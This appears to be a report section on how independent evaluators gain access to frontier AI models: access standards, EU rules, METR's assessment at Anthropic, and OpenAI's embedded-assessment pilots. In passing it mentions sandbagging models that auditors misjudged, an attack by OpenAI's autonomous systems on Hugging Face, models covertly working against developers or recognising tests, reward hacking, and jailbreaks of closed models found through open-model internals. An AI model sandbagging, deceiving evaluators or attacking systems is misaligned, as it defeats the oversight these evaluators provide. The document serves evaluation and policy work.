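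Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a rule in May 2026 for deciding how much access is enough. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it or that an alternative works as well. At a minimum, Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.

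They also want companies to let outsiders query any models the companies have steered to suppress awareness of being tested. This should be one of the easier requests to grant, because evaluators can read the steered model's text without seeing its activations. Equal access is a good standard when a company tests its own models thoroughly, but if its internal tests are weak, the standard requires little beyond the minimum list.

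None of these safeguards prevents people from mistaking access for evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The game with the sandbagging models supports both points, since auditors who had the weights still misjudged most of them.

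### What outsiders have used so far, and what it cost

Outsiders have made more progress with on-site work than with enclaves or interfaces to internals. White-box access to closed models had not reached the pilot stage by January 2026.

In early 2026, several companies gave METR more access than usual for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company provided its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

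In a longer assessment at Anthropic, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Querying Claude could not have answered this, because most of the evidence was in company records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

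METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

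METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore got a better-informed judgement than queries could have supported, but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

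Such work also needs funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the payment does not depend on the findings. An evaluator that works unpaid avoids this conflict but must find funding elsewhere.

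### What the rules require

EU law gives regulators a firmer right to access than it gives independent auditors. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. The article gives no access to auditors the Commission has not appointed.

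Apollo Research reports that, under Appendix 3.4 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate. Appendix 3.5 generally requires companies to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, and suggests that the US government could set similar standards when it buys AI for high-stakes uses.

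The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is a voluntary set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators can use it to report the terms they worked under, so that readers can compare evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was among its early uses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a company's systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, unlike Charnock and colleagues' similarly named AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an evaluator receives. Neither AEF-1 nor the AAL scale forces a company to grant access.

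### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic said these embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff directly. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged similar "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his pledge followed new details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella also spoke in favour of embedding evaluators.

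Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack to argue that AI companies should embed outside evaluators. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk then depends partly on how well the company monitors it. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check the earlier versions or the monitoring.

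More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Stephen Casper, signed an open letter on 18 September about the terms such evaluators would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
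2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to time-limited redactions for a few specific reasons, and communicate with the board without a filter.
4. Companies should not retaliate against unfavourable findings, and evaluators need confidence that their funding will continue after such findings.
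5. Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

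In September, OpenAI published its expectations of assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the OpenAI passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

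| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will monitor and debug | Model internals, which its researchers will analyse with Goodfire's own tools |
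| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts |

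This is much more than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier versions of a model and its training records let an assessor study how a fault developed, and monitoring records are directly relevant to the question METR said it could not settle from outside. Goodfire's agreement also gives an outside organisation access to internals, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to ask how independent the assessment will be.

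Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people most likely to point out something the company has missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

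OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Judged by the open letter's conditions, the terms are strongest on independence and reporting to the board. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its own report and can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Having four assessors who cover different subjects also meets part of the letter's second condition.

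The restrictions on publication are harder to reconcile with the letter. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, a broader category than the letter allows. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The public may therefore learn little from Transluce about the stage of development that embedded evaluators are supposed to open to outside scrutiny, even if the board's committee learns a great deal.

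The pilots are too recent to judge by their findings. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December 2026, and Transluce plans to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, but anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model's internals without needing a developer's permission. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so researchers can now probe, steer and fine-tune a fairly recent model. Others can repeat the work on the same weights, which they could not do with METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic. Auditors could also use an open-weight model as the mock model for developing code before they submit it to a closed developer's interface.

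Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that attackers had first found by searching with an open model's internals. An auditor can use the same approach because a single query is often enough to check whether a prompt works on the closed model.

Other findings are much harder to check. Suppose a probe detects no sign that an open-weight model recognises a test. An auditor can't conclude that a closed model would not recognise it, and can't run the probe on the closed model to find out. Developers also train their models differently, and in *AuditBench*, differences in training strongly affected which tools worked.

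A lag of even a few months can also matter. In the simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 attacked in most runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. If two successive models from one company can differ that much, a study of another company's older model is weak evidence about how the newest closed model will behave. Such a study is more useful as a source of methods and hypotheses, which an auditor then has to test on the closed model.
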